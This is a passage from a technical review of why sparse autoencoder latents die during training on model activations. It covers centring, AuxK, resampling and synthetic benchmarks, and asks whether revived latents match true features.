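The last column includes the latents in the middle column. Across 454 layers of real models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the initial ReLU death rate and 0.89 with the initial TopK death rate. The ReLU formula works best as an upper bound, because real signals sometimes have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations from the average, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. Such inputs activate latents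 that the formula counts as dead.

Removing the average shows that it causes the deaths, which the correlations alone would not show. Starting the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the average activation eliminates the shift. This reduced initial deaths from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any rescue loss. The type of average matters, because a few tokens with extreme activations can distort the ordinary mean. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents started dead without centring and 92% with the ordinary mean. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, left none dead.

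### Why AuxK helps only up to a point

Without centring, some of these latents recover during training. "Outranked" latents, which have a positive pre-activation that never reaches the top $k$, recover differently from "below zero" latents, whose pre-activation is negative on every input. Neither kind receives a gradient from the ordinary loss, so their recovery depends on changes elsewhere in the autoencoder.

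An outranked latent can revive only if the winning latents fire less strongly. At first, they fire strongly because together they have to reconstruct the large average. Once they have learned to do this, their activations fall, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top $k$. A latent below zero can revive only if the shared bias moves towards the average and cancels the latent's negative shift.

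Simon and colleagues separated the two routes on synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$ by freezing the bias in some runs. Outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps whether or not the bias was frozen. Latents below zero revived only when the bias was free to move, and even then slowly, with some still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient of an encoder weight scales with the input, so it grows with the average activation, while the gradient of the bias does not. Also, once live latents reconstruct the average, little error is left to push the bias in a consistent direction. With all other weights frozen, the bias covered 99% of the distance to the average in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had covered only 87% after a million. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of latents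 were still dead.

AuxK helps by preventing new deaths. It does not speed up the bias or give a gradient to latents below zero. When the winning latents reduce their activations, some latents overshoot and fall below zero, where they can recover only through the slow route. At $\gamma = 20$, about one latent died this way for every two that revived, and at $\gamma = 30$ about as many died as revived. AuxK gives outranked latents a gradient that helps keep them above zero. This nearly eliminated the new deaths up to $\gamma = 20$, but no longer helped at $\gamma = 30$.

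Simon and colleagues partly explain the limit by saying that, at high $\gamma$, most latents below zero started there. But by their formula, the share that starts below zero changes little over the relevant range, from 42% at $\gamma = 20$ to 44% at $\gamma = 30$. The slower bias and AuxK's failure to prevent new deaths probably matter more.

Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the average activation, which $\gamma$ leaves out. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both have $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but the average activation is 160 times as large in the AlphaFold3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3 and 83% for ESM3.

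Other rescue methods have different problems when the average is large. Ghost gradients produce a gradient proportional to $\exp(a_j)$, which is tiny when the shift puts $a_j$ far below zero. Simon and colleagues suspect that this is why the method didn't fix these deaths in their ReLU dictionaries. Resampling overwrites the weights, so it doesn't need a gradient, but the vectors it copies may be mostly the average. At $\gamma = 8$, a typical uncentred activation points within about 7 degrees of the average, and two typical activations are about 10 degrees apart, so latents copied from them would start as near-duplicates. Copying residuals avoids this once the live latents or the bias have learned the average.

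### Activations that vary in few directions

Even after centring, many latents can start out dead if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variation. It is defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to one. In several language models, the effective rank was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention layers' outputs and about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

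Dictionaries trained on attention outputs also had many more dead latents. With 32,768 latents and 32 active per input, 90% died on the attention output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7% on the residual stream. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents but don't establish the mechanism. But effective rank doesn't explain all the differences. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have nearly equal effective ranks, 3,611 and 3,634, yet 46% of latents died at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23.

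Simon and colleagues propose a mechanism based mainly on the genome model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance. Latents whose encoder vectors align with those directions have the most variable pre-activations, so they are usually the ones selected by top-$k$. A latent that responds more weakly to the same signal peaks on the same inputs as the stronger ones and never outranks them. In Evo1, centring reduced the share of latents that started dead from 96% to only 73%. When they then gradually evened out the variance across directions, the share fell steadily to zero. Since they changed only the geometry of the activations, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across layers.

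Evening out the variance also changes what the dictionary learns, because the loss then counts errors in faint directions as heavily as errors in strong ones. Wang and colleagues instead start all latents inside the subspace where the activations vary most, without changing the data or the loss. Starting them in a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the choice of subspace matters. Together with a modified optimiser, their method cut dead latents from 87% to under 1% in a dictionary of a million latents. The ordinary optimiser's averages of past gradients become outdated while a latent is silent, so when the latent fires, it can receive an oversized update that silences it again. The modified version updates these averages only for latents with a gradient.

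Few live latents pointed into the faint directions with either initialization, and none had a cosine similarity of 0.15 or more with the subspace that the new initialization avoids. Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal there may be too weak to learn or the subspace may contain no complete features. In either case, the dictionary loses little when latents start outside that subspace.

Latents can die during training even from a good starting point. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU dictionary on an image-generation model with a strong sparsity penalty. The average activation left none of its latents dead at the start, but about 80% were dead by the end. Such a death could carry some information about the model, because the latent had a chance to learn but its activity did not improve reconstruction enough to offset the sparsity penalty.

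### How the random start selects survivors

Where the average activation causes the deaths, the formulas also show that survival is arbitrary. At $\gamma = 15$, a latent reaches the top 64 of 8,192 only if its shift is at least 2.14 standard deviations above the average shift. In 4,096 dimensions, its encoder vector must therefore tilt at least about two degrees from perpendicular towards the average activation. About 2% of latents have such a tilt by chance, regardless of whether they would have learned useful features.

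A dictionary without rescue is therefore also a product of its training procedure. The surviving latents have to reconstruct the average as well as everything else, and a different random start would leave different latents alive. Dictionaries trained with and without AuxK differ both in the number of live latents and in how some of them learned their directions. Centring is a useful third condition because it keeps latents alive without training them on the residual.

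This argument is weaker for language models. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, usually with 8,192 latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures, but Simon and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues' recipe already included centring. If Gao and colleagues also centred the activations in those runs, their average cannot explain the deaths, so some other feature of the initialisation or training must.

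### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

Even if every latent is alive, the dictionary may not contain the model's features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this under favourable assumptions. Each activation is a sum of $n$ true features with fixed directions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and non-negative strengths. Each feature is absent from at least a share $S$ of inputs, and the features occur independently. If features are rare enough, inputs rarely contain more than one, and the loss is approximately

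$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j\,\lVert f_j - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} f_j)\rVert^2.$$

The weight $M_j$ grows with how often and how strongly feature $j$ occurs on its own. This loss is zero if and only if each feature comes out unchanged when it occurs alone. But the condition doesn't require any decoder vector to match a feature, and many solutions can satisfy it if there are more latents than features. Tang and colleagues show a solution for four true directions in which the loss is close to zero but no learned direction matches a true one.

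This limits the argument that reconstruction guards against invented features. The limit applies equally to dictionaries trained with and without rescue, because the loss has the same solutions either way. A rescue method can only influence which solution training finds.

The approximation holds only in a narrow range. The theorem allows each feature to occur on up to $1/n$ of inputs and bounds the error by $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared reconstruction error. At the limit of $1/n$ the bound equals $C$, so it is informative only when features are much rarer. In the synthetic benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to test the theory, 1,000 features each occur on 1% of inputs, so about ten are active at a time. They list the extreme sparsity and the independence of features among the limitations.

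### A latent that serves two features

Tang and colleagues also argue that training can get stuck at poor solutions, and give an example with two features and two latents. Let the features be "date", along (1,0), and "obligation", along (0,1). They have equal weight and never occur together, and only one latent may fire per input. One latent has encoder vector (1,1) and decoder vector (1/2,1/2). The other is dead, with all its weights at zero.

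The live latent outputs (1/2,1/2) for either feature. The residual is (1/2,-1/2) for a date and (-1/2,1/2) for an obligation. Each residual has a squared length of 1/2, so the total loss is 1.

Gradient descent leaves all the weights unchanged. The two residuals pull the decoder vector in opposite directions and cancel. Both are also perpendicular to the decoder vector, so the error would not fall if the live latent fired more or less strongly, and the encoder vector does not change. The dead latent receives no gradient. The loss would still be 1 if the live latent represented dates perfectly and ignored obligations, and only a second live latent can reduce it.

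Tang and colleagues overgeneralize when they claim that such a stopping point exists for every division of the features among latents in which at least one latent represents several features, as long as some encoder can produce the division. Their proof handles the decoder's gradient correctly, but in the encoder's gradient it replaces each feature's direction with a single number, and the claim fails for features of unequal weight. Suppose dates have a weight of 2 and obligations a weight of 1. If the encoder vector is (1,1), the best decoder vector is (2/3,1/3). The best encoder vector for that decoder vector is then (1.2,0.6). Each further adjustment tilts the latent more towards dates, until it represents only dates.

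A mixture of equally important features can persist. Other mixtures separate, though slowly if the weights are close. The dead latent stays dead in both cases.

Larger experiments are consistent with training ending at poor stopping points, but they don't show that it does. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, reports that some dictionaries still have many nearly dead latents when only a few latents may fire per input, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents fire occasionally, but less than once in the period after which the benchmark counts a latent as dead. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign of poor local minima. Tang and colleagues found that resampling lowered the loss of a dictionary trained on Llama, but any method that increases the number of latents in use could do that.

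### What happens when the dead latent revives

We can continue the example by hand, allowing several latents to fire at once, to illustrate what rescue might do. Tang and colleagues do not prove the result of this continuation.

Suppose AuxK trains the dead latent on the residuals, and the two features again have equal weight. If the latent responds equally to both features, the residuals cancel and its decoder vector doesn't move. If it responds mainly to obligations, its decoder vector moves towards (-1/2,1/2), which is "obligation minus date", a feature the data don't contain. This direction arises because the live latent wrongly adds half a date whenever an obligation is present, and the revived latent learns to subtract that half.

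Resampling would have done better here, because copying an input that contains only an obligation gives exactly (0,1). In the earlier example with the activation (3,1), the residual was closer to the missing feature than the whole input was. Copying an input works well when features occur alone, and training on residuals does when the live latents already represent the other features accurately. With unequal weights, it would therefore help to wait before applying AuxK. Once the live latent represents only dates, the residual for an obligation is (0,1), and AuxK pulls the dead latent towards the true feature.

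Now suppose ordinary training continues with ReLU and no sparsity penalty. The original latent still fires on both features, and the revived one only on obligations. Reconstruction is perfect if their decoder vectors become (1,0) and (-1,1), since

$$(0,1) = 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(-1,1).$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any combination of the two features, so the loss is exactly zero and training stops, even though the learned directions are not the true pair. A researcher who looked at when the revived latent fires would label it "obligation", which correctly describes the information present. But adding its decoder vector to the model's activations would also subtract a date, so the vector would not be one of the model's own units.

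A sparsity penalty is lower for the true pair, which reconstructs an obligation with a total activation of 1 rather than the other pair's 2. Training can also move between the two pairs without increasing the error. If the original latent's response to obligations shrinks from 1 to $t$ while the revived latent's decoder vector becomes $(-t,1)$, the reconstruction stays perfect and the total activation falls to $1+t$. The penalty can therefore gradually remove the distortion that the rescue introduced.

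TopK has no such penalty, and whether it rules out the wrong pair depends on $k$. When $k = 1$, the wrong pair cannot reconstruct an obligation, because that takes both latents, but when $k = 2$ it can, and nothing favours the true pair. TopK is therefore most likely to correct the revived latent when $k$ is close to the number of features that are actually active.

With a spare latent, rescue could lead to a solution that contains no true feature. Suppose two dead latents revive, one on each residual. The dictionary then has the decoder vectors (1/2,1/2), (1/2,-1/2) and (-1/2,1/2), and it reconstructs both features perfectly. A sparsity penalty that accounts for the length of the decoder vectors again favours the true pair. As the penalty takes effect, the revived latents turn towards the true features, and the original mixed latent fades out.

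The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong features. Tang and colleagues discuss feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops firing on a special case because another latent has taken it over. For example, a "dog" latent might fire on every breed except border collies. If "dog" lies along (1,0) and border collies add (0,1), a border collie is (1,1). A live "dog" latent then leaves a residual of (0,1), so AuxK would point the revived latent at the correct extra feature. But two latents need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct a border collie, while a single unit-length latent along (1,1) needs only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore distorts the correct direction supplied by AuxK.

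### When the solution is close to unique

Some theoretical results are more encouraging, but only under strict conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, for autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share weights, the true features are an optimal solution if they almost never occur together, there are at least as many latents as features, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The last condition rules out most superposition, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such directions, or 1,536 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

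Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder rules out the pair (1,0) and (-1,1). If the encoder also used those vectors, an obligation would activate only the revived latent and be reconstructed as (-1,1). Sharing weights still allows the solution with three latents, which reconstructs each feature perfectly if all three vectors have unit length. The paper's uniqueness theorem must therefore rely on further conditions when a ReLU dictionary has spare latents. Gao and colleagues only initialize the encoder and decoder vectors to be parallel, so they can diverge during training.

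Even the right dictionary doesn't always determine which latents should fire. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. For example, if the direction for "deadline" lies halfway between those for "date" and "obligation", one encoder can represent a deadline with the "deadline" latent alone, while another uses "date" and "obligation" together.

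They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the activations are nearly unique. The main one concerns the latents that fire on either of two randomly chosen inputs. Any weighted sum of their decoder vectors must have about the same length as it would if the vectors were perpendicular. The reconstruction must also be accurate, and the latents must fire in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.

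Rescue could do damage by violating this condition. As the earlier TopK example showed, AuxK can train a dead latent into a near-duplicate of a live one. The difference between the two vectors is then close to zero, whereas the difference between perpendicular unit vectors has length 1.41. The condition fails, and the autoencoder can divide an activation between the two latents in many ways. Opposite vectors cause the same failure because they cancel when added, and the two revived latents in the three-latent solution are exact opposites. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such opposing pairs, which they attribute to activation functions that allow only positive values. Opposing pairs alone are therefore not a sign of rescue.

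Researchers can measure the condition on a trained dictionary without knowing the true features. But Nelson and colleagues define a solution as identifiable if independent training runs converge on it, and runs can converge on a wrong solution. For instance, if two features always occur together, every run may learn the same merged latent.

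## Tests on synthetic data where the true features are known

With synthetic data, a researcher chooses a set of feature directions, makes each activation by adding a few of them together at random strengths, and trains a dictionary on the results. The researcher can then compare the decoder vectors with the chosen directions. This is the only setting where anyone can directly check whether a revived latent matches a true feature.

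### How the studies score a match

The studies measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, but they pair latents with features differently. Korznikov and colleagues find the latent nearest to each true feature and count similarities above 0.8. *SynthSAEBench* pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total similarity, ignores the sign, and averages over the pairs to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

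The nearest-latent rule doesn't penalise surplus latents. A dictionary could contain a thousand directions that match no true feature and still score perfectly, as long as every true feature had one good match. If there are as many latents as features, one-to-one matching does penalise a duplicate, because the second copy has to pair with some other feature. The second copy will still score slightly above zero, because even an unrelated direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 random features in 768 dimensions.

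Latents can score well under both rules without pointing exactly along a true feature. In the earlier example, the dead latent that learned the residual (0.5, 1) was 27 degrees from the missing feature, but its similarity of 0.89 would count as a recovery. The decoder vectors (1,0) and (-1,1), which reconstruct dates and obligations perfectly by subtracting one from the other, have an MCC of 0.85 even though only one of them is a true feature. When a score is high, the latents lie near true features but can still have the kind of distortion that rescue might introduce.

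### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. Each input had 20 active features on average, and the target number of active latents was also 20. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries. A Matryoshka dictionary has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.

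In one test, every feature occurred on about 0.6% of inputs. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while the other three dictionaries recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3). Those three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic test, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

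Reconstruction is a poor guide here because rare features contribute little to the total error. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of features, each missed feature would occur on fewer than about 1 in 1,100 inputs, and all the missed features together would make up only 1.4% of feature occurrences. The total error would barely change whether or not a rescue method captured them correctly.

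Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They don't report whether the synthetic runs used a rescue loss, so we can't tell from the experiment whether rescue helped TopK or failed to help the other methods.

### A better target for the auxiliary loss

*SynthSAEBench* varies the method used to revive dormant latents. Its data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active per input. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and children of the same parent are never active together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably contains more features than any dictionary has latents.

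The variation concerns Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested groups here contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Standard AuxK trains all dead latents on the residual of the full dictionary, which is a poor target for those in the smallest group. If that group has no latent for "dog" but a later latent represents it, the full residual contains no trace of "dog". AuxK then trains the dead early latent on whatever the whole dictionary still misses, instead of on "dog". The improved loss uses a separate residual for each group, so it trains dead latents on what their own group misses.

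The improved loss produced better dictionaries with fewer dead latents, especially when few latents could be active at once. This is the cleanest test of rescue among the synthetic studies because the two versions differ only in the auxiliary loss. However, it compares one rescue method with another and has no condition without rescue. The new loss both revives more latents and changes what they learn, so either effect could explain the improvement.

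Even the best Matryoshka dictionaries made many errors about when features were present. Their F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries failed to isolate.

### Latents that fire too rarely to be correct

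The nearly dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* persisted despite an auxiliary loss when only 15 latents could be active per input. They were not detecting rare features, as such latents might in a language model, because even the rarest features occur on roughly 1 in 2,000 inputs. A latent that correctly detected one of those features would fire several hundred times in the million test inputs.

AuxK can therefore make a dead latent fire occasionally without making it represent a feature. This supports Ayonrinde's decision to revive "dying" latents as well as dead ones. But these latents can be identified as underused only because the true feature frequencies are known.

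### Resampling and forced firing

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* has the largest reported gains from changes that include reviving dormant latents. It uses the *SynthSAEBench* generator, simplified so that a child feature's strength no longer depends on its parent's. The dictionaries have 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, so they could in principle recover every feature. The scores are based on one-to-one matching between latents and features.

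The paper compares its new method, BeFOND, with several standard dictionaries, and for three of these it also reports a modified recipe. The BatchTopK recipe adds MinFire for the first 90% of training. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes resample silent latents every 2,500 updates during the first 80% of training, and point them along reconstruction residuals. A latent is eligible for resampling after 1,000 updates without firing in JumpReLU, or 100 in Matryoshka.

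| Dictionary | Added step | Target for active latents | Dead latents | MCC | F1 on rarest quarter of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | MinFire | 35 → 45 | 1,672 → 504 | 0.54 → 0.81 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | Resampling | 45 → 40 | 8,092 → 367 | 0.48 → 0.86 | 0.19 → 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | Resampling | 20 → 35 | 5,159 → 495 | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.41 → 0.85 |

The figures before the arrows are averages over three random seeds, and those after the arrows come from a single seed. The gains are far larger than the differences between seeds in the plain runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other changes in training are harder to rule out, because the modified recipes also lower the learning rate near the end of training and change the target for active latents. BatchTopK and Matryoshka apparently had an auxiliary loss in both versions, so their results compare less rescue with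 more. The plain JumpReLU dictionary apparently had none, so its results come closest to comparing training with and without rescue.

The number of active latents can greatly affect how closely latents match the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench* data, with 20 and then 100 active latents. The increase raised the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK, 0.44 to 0.50 for JumpReLU, and 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka. They report no change in rescue between these runs.

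Part of the Matryoshka gain in the table may therefore come from raising its target from 20 to 35, since the data have about 34 active features per input. JumpReLU's target fell from 45 to 40, so extra active latents can't explain its improvement. The lower target might still have helped because it is closer to the true number, and the learning rate may also have contributed.

### Are the additional live latents true or false?

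The number of dead latents limits how much of each gain could come from revival. The modified BatchTopK dictionary has 1,168 more live latents than the plain one, about 7% of the dictionary. Even if each of them went from a similarity of zero to a perfect match, the MCC would rise by only 0.07, but it rose by 0.28. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better directions among latents that would have been alive anyway. MinFire could have caused this, since it also affects live latents, but so could the learning rate or the new target.

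For JumpReLU, revival could account for the whole gain. The modified dictionary has about 7,700 more live latents, almost half of the total. Even if the other live latents, as many as the plain dictionary had, all matched a feature perfectly, the additional 7,700 would need an average similarity of about 0.75 to produce an MCC of 0.86. Random directions would have an average similarity of about 0.15. The dictionary also became much better at detecting when the rarest features occur, with its F1 score on them rising from 0.19 to 0.73. This is the best synthetic evidence that revived latents mostly move towards true features, although it comes from one run in which several things changed.

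The averages can't show whether false latents increased as well. An MCC of 0.86 could mean that nearly every latent is slightly misaligned with its feature, or that 72% of latents match a feature exactly while the other 28%, about 4,600 latents, have a similarity of only 0.5. But the score limits how many latents can be duplicates, which were a particular worry with training on residuals. If surplus copies score 0.15, they can make up at most about 16% of the modified JumpReLU dictionary.

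A latent with the right direction can also fire on the wrong inputs. The modified BatchTopK dictionary has 45 active latents on an average input, but the data have only about 34 active features, so at least 11 of those latents have no active feature of their own to represent. Its MCC is close to that of the modified JumpReLU dictionary (0.81 against 0.86), but its F1 score over all features is much lower (0.68 against 0.85). A researcher who labelled its latents from the inputs that activate them would be misled more often than one would expect from their directions alone.

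These results make it likely that rescue can add many approximately correct latents to a dictionary that would otherwise have few. Testing whether it also adds false ones would require a comparison that changes only the rescue step, uses several seeds, and reports each revived latent's similarity to the true features separately from that of the other latents.

### Keeping latents alive is not enough

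Among the other dictionaries in the natural-gradient comparison, the number of live latents tracked recovery only loosely. A ReLU dictionary with a sparsity penalty had only 149 dead latents out of 16,384, but its MCC was 0.65. The plain JumpReLU dictionary had half its latents dead and an MCC of 0.48. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, had two dead latents and an MCC of 0.81.

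A dictionary with fewer dead latents can be worse at recovering the true features. With the 16,384 features compressed into 256 dimensions and dictionaries of 4,096 latents, JumpReLU had about 1,235 dead latents and BatchTopK about 160. JumpReLU still recovered the features better, with an MCC of 0.56 against 0.49.

BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.90 with at most one dead latent, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. It has no encoder and instead adjusts the latents' activations repeatedly for each input. A latent that accounts for part of the input suppresses others that overlap with it. BeFOND also scales the updates to compensate for the slow learning of rare features. Under ordinary training, a feature that occurs on 1 in 2,000 inputs contributes to the average gradient on only those inputs, so its decoder vector moves slowly even if its latent is alive.

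One variant of BeFOND removed the suppression, so overlapping latents could only reinforce each other. In 256 dimensions, it kept almost all of the 4,096 latents alive but had an MCC of 0.28. A random direction in that space has a similarity of about 0.25 with the nearest of 16,384 features, so the dictionary had learned almost nothing. With suppression alone, the MCC was 0.69.

Fitting the residual error can lower the loss without finding features, even in data made entirely of features. *SynthSAEBench* showed this when it tested matching pursuit with 4,096 latents and packed the features into fewer and fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more. Matching pursuit's reconstructions improved while its match with the true features got worse, because it had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. This doesn't show that AuxK has the same effect, since matching pursuit fits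 the residual error on every input, whereas AuxK does so only for dead latents during training.

### Supplying some of the correct directions

Tang and colleagues' method, feature anchoring, constrains some of the learned features to the directions of known features, rather than to directions taken from inputs or residuals. Their synthetic benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, generates activations that follow the assumptions of their theory. They report that feature anchoring substantially improves recovery on synthetic benchmarks and on the representations of real networks.

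The two-feature example from the theory suggests how anchoring some latents could help the others. In that example, AuxK could train the dead latent to represent "obligation minus date" because the live latent responded to both features. Fixing the live latent to the true "date" direction would remove that error, so AuxK would train the dead latent on obligations instead.

Anchored latents match their features by construction, so an overall recovery score rises even if the remaining latents learn nothing new. The informative measure is recovery of the features that were not supplied. In a language model, someone has to find the anchors first, for instance from labelled examples. A direction found that way shows that the information is present, but it may not be one of the model's own units.

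### What the synthetic data leave out

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data occur independently. This favours rescue, because training corrects a tilted latent more easily when its features often occur apart. When *SynthSAEBench* increased the correlations between features, most dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but detected individual features slightly less well, as one would expect if they merged correlated features into single latents.

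*SynthSAEBench* includes correlations and trees, but its rarest features may be easier than rare features in language. The generator assigns the more frequent features to the trees first, so most of the rarest quarter probably have no parents or siblings. The large gains on rare features in the table may therefore be weak evidence about rare special cases of a common concept, where the sparsity penalty can favour a merged latent. Even the rarest features occur about 100,000 times in 200 million training samples, so a latent revived late in training still gets many examples that can correct it, unlike a latent for a much rarer concept in a language model.

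Latents may also die for different reasons in synthetic data than in real models. *SynthSAEBench* adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to activations with a typical length of 28, so it doesn't reproduce the large average activation that causes latents to die in some protein models. Simon and colleagues studied that case with synthetic activations that had one dominant, nearly constant dimension. The share of dead latents rose every time they increased the average relative to the variation. Good results for revival methods on *SynthSAEBench* may not carry over to such activations, where AuxK helps only up to a point.

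All of these generators build activations by adding up fixed directions, so the own-unit claim has a definite answer. A real network may represent some concepts as curves or multidimensional subspaces, and the claim would be neither clearly true nor clearly false of a latent that covers part of one. The synthetic activations also don't feed into any later computation, so these tests don't check the use claim.

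## Dictionaries trained on real models with and without rescue

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check revived latents against one, as they can with synthetic data. They can train dictionaries on the same activations with and without rescue and compare the results. They can also look for groups of latents that seem to come from the training procedure instead of the model. The clearest such group appeared in the study that introduced resampling.

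### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. In many of their dictionaries, the densities formed two groups. In one dictionary, latents in the more active group fired on about 1 in 100,000 tokens, and those in the rarer group on about 1 in 10 million. Almost all latents in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were, though ideally every latent that fires at all would be meaningful. The researchers named the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and concluded that it was an artifact of training the autoencoder.

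When a dictionary had many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the firing rates of the two groups overlapped. The groups still separated clearly when the researchers also considered each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. Ultralow latents can therefore be recognisable from their weights and firing rates before anyone tries to interpret them.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, found a similar cluster when he replicated the work on another one-layer model. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, he reported that more than half of his latents fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder vectors did not share a direction. This encoder direction reappeared when he trained with a different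 random seed, which he took as a sign that it reflected something true about the model, though he couldn't work out what it represented. When he forced the autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed along a different one.

In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation for the ultralow latents. These latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ before encoding, so each of these neurons gives the encoder nearly the same non-zero value on every input. A weight on a constant input works like a bias, and these weights kept the latents inactive.

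The gradient shows how this happens. Suppose neuron $j$ is always close to zero, and let $b_j$ be its entry in $b_{\text{pre}}$. If the loss would fall if a latent fired less, its gradient $g$ with respect to the pre-activation is positive. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the latent's weight on neuron $j$, and through it the pre-activation on later inputs, by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta g\,(x_j-b_j)\approx \eta g\,b_j, \qquad \Delta a \approx -\eta g\,b_j^2.$$

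The change has the same sign every time, so it accumulates. All latents share $b_j$, so those that the loss keeps pushing down drift in the same direction. According to Anthropic, healthy latents put similar weight on these neurons but also have large weights on others.

Anthropic attributes the downward push to the sparsity penalty, which kills latents before they find a useful direction. For a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the sum of activations, the gradient of the loss with respect to an active latent's activation is $\lambda - 2\,d_i\cdot r$, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector and $r$ is the residual. Firing more strongly therefore lowers the loss only if $d_i\cdot r$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. In the 512-dimensional activation space of Bricken and colleagues' study, a random unit vector's dot product with the residual is typically about 4% of the residual's length, and is negative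 as often as positive. The pushes on a latent with a random decoder vector would therefore roughly cancel without the penalty, but the penalty makes them point downward on average.

This account also explains why the encoder direction reappeared with a new seed. The direction depends on which neurons in the language model are nearly silent, and retraining the dictionary doesn't change that. Nanda was right that the direction reflected the model, but the latents along it still didn't represent a concept, so an artifact can reproduce across seeds. Anthropic describes the decoder vectors as indistinguishable from random, and random vectors would not match between runs, so comparing them would have exposed this artifact.

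### Rescue or the sparsity penalty?

Resampling could have added latents to the cluster. A resampled latent may start out firing on a large share of the data, and if its new direction isn't useful enough, the penalty drives its firing rate back down. The test for dead latents can then miss it. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about ten times in the 100 million activations that Bricken and colleagues checked, so it would almost never have counted as dead. It would have stayed in the dictionary without being useful or being resampled again.

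Most of the evidence nevertheless points to the penalty. Bricken and colleagues found that resampling increased the number of latents in the more active, interpretable group. They also found that more of the ultralow latents died completely with longer training, as expected if these latents were already dying.

The rescue method may have affected the cluster's size. About 7% of latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary belonged to the cluster, compared with about 60% in Nanda's replication, which revived rare latents with fresh random weights instead of copied inputs. If copying inputs had created the cluster, one would expect it to be larger in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects studied different language models and used different training code. A firmer answer would require comparing dictionaries trained with the same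 penalty that differ only in whether and how they revive latents.

### Resampling against its alternatives

Bricken and colleagues found that resampling dead latents worked better than leaving them alone or giving them new random weights. They call the evidence for their training choices anecdotal, because they introduced the changes at different times and the changes can interact. Resampling also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when they resampled too often.

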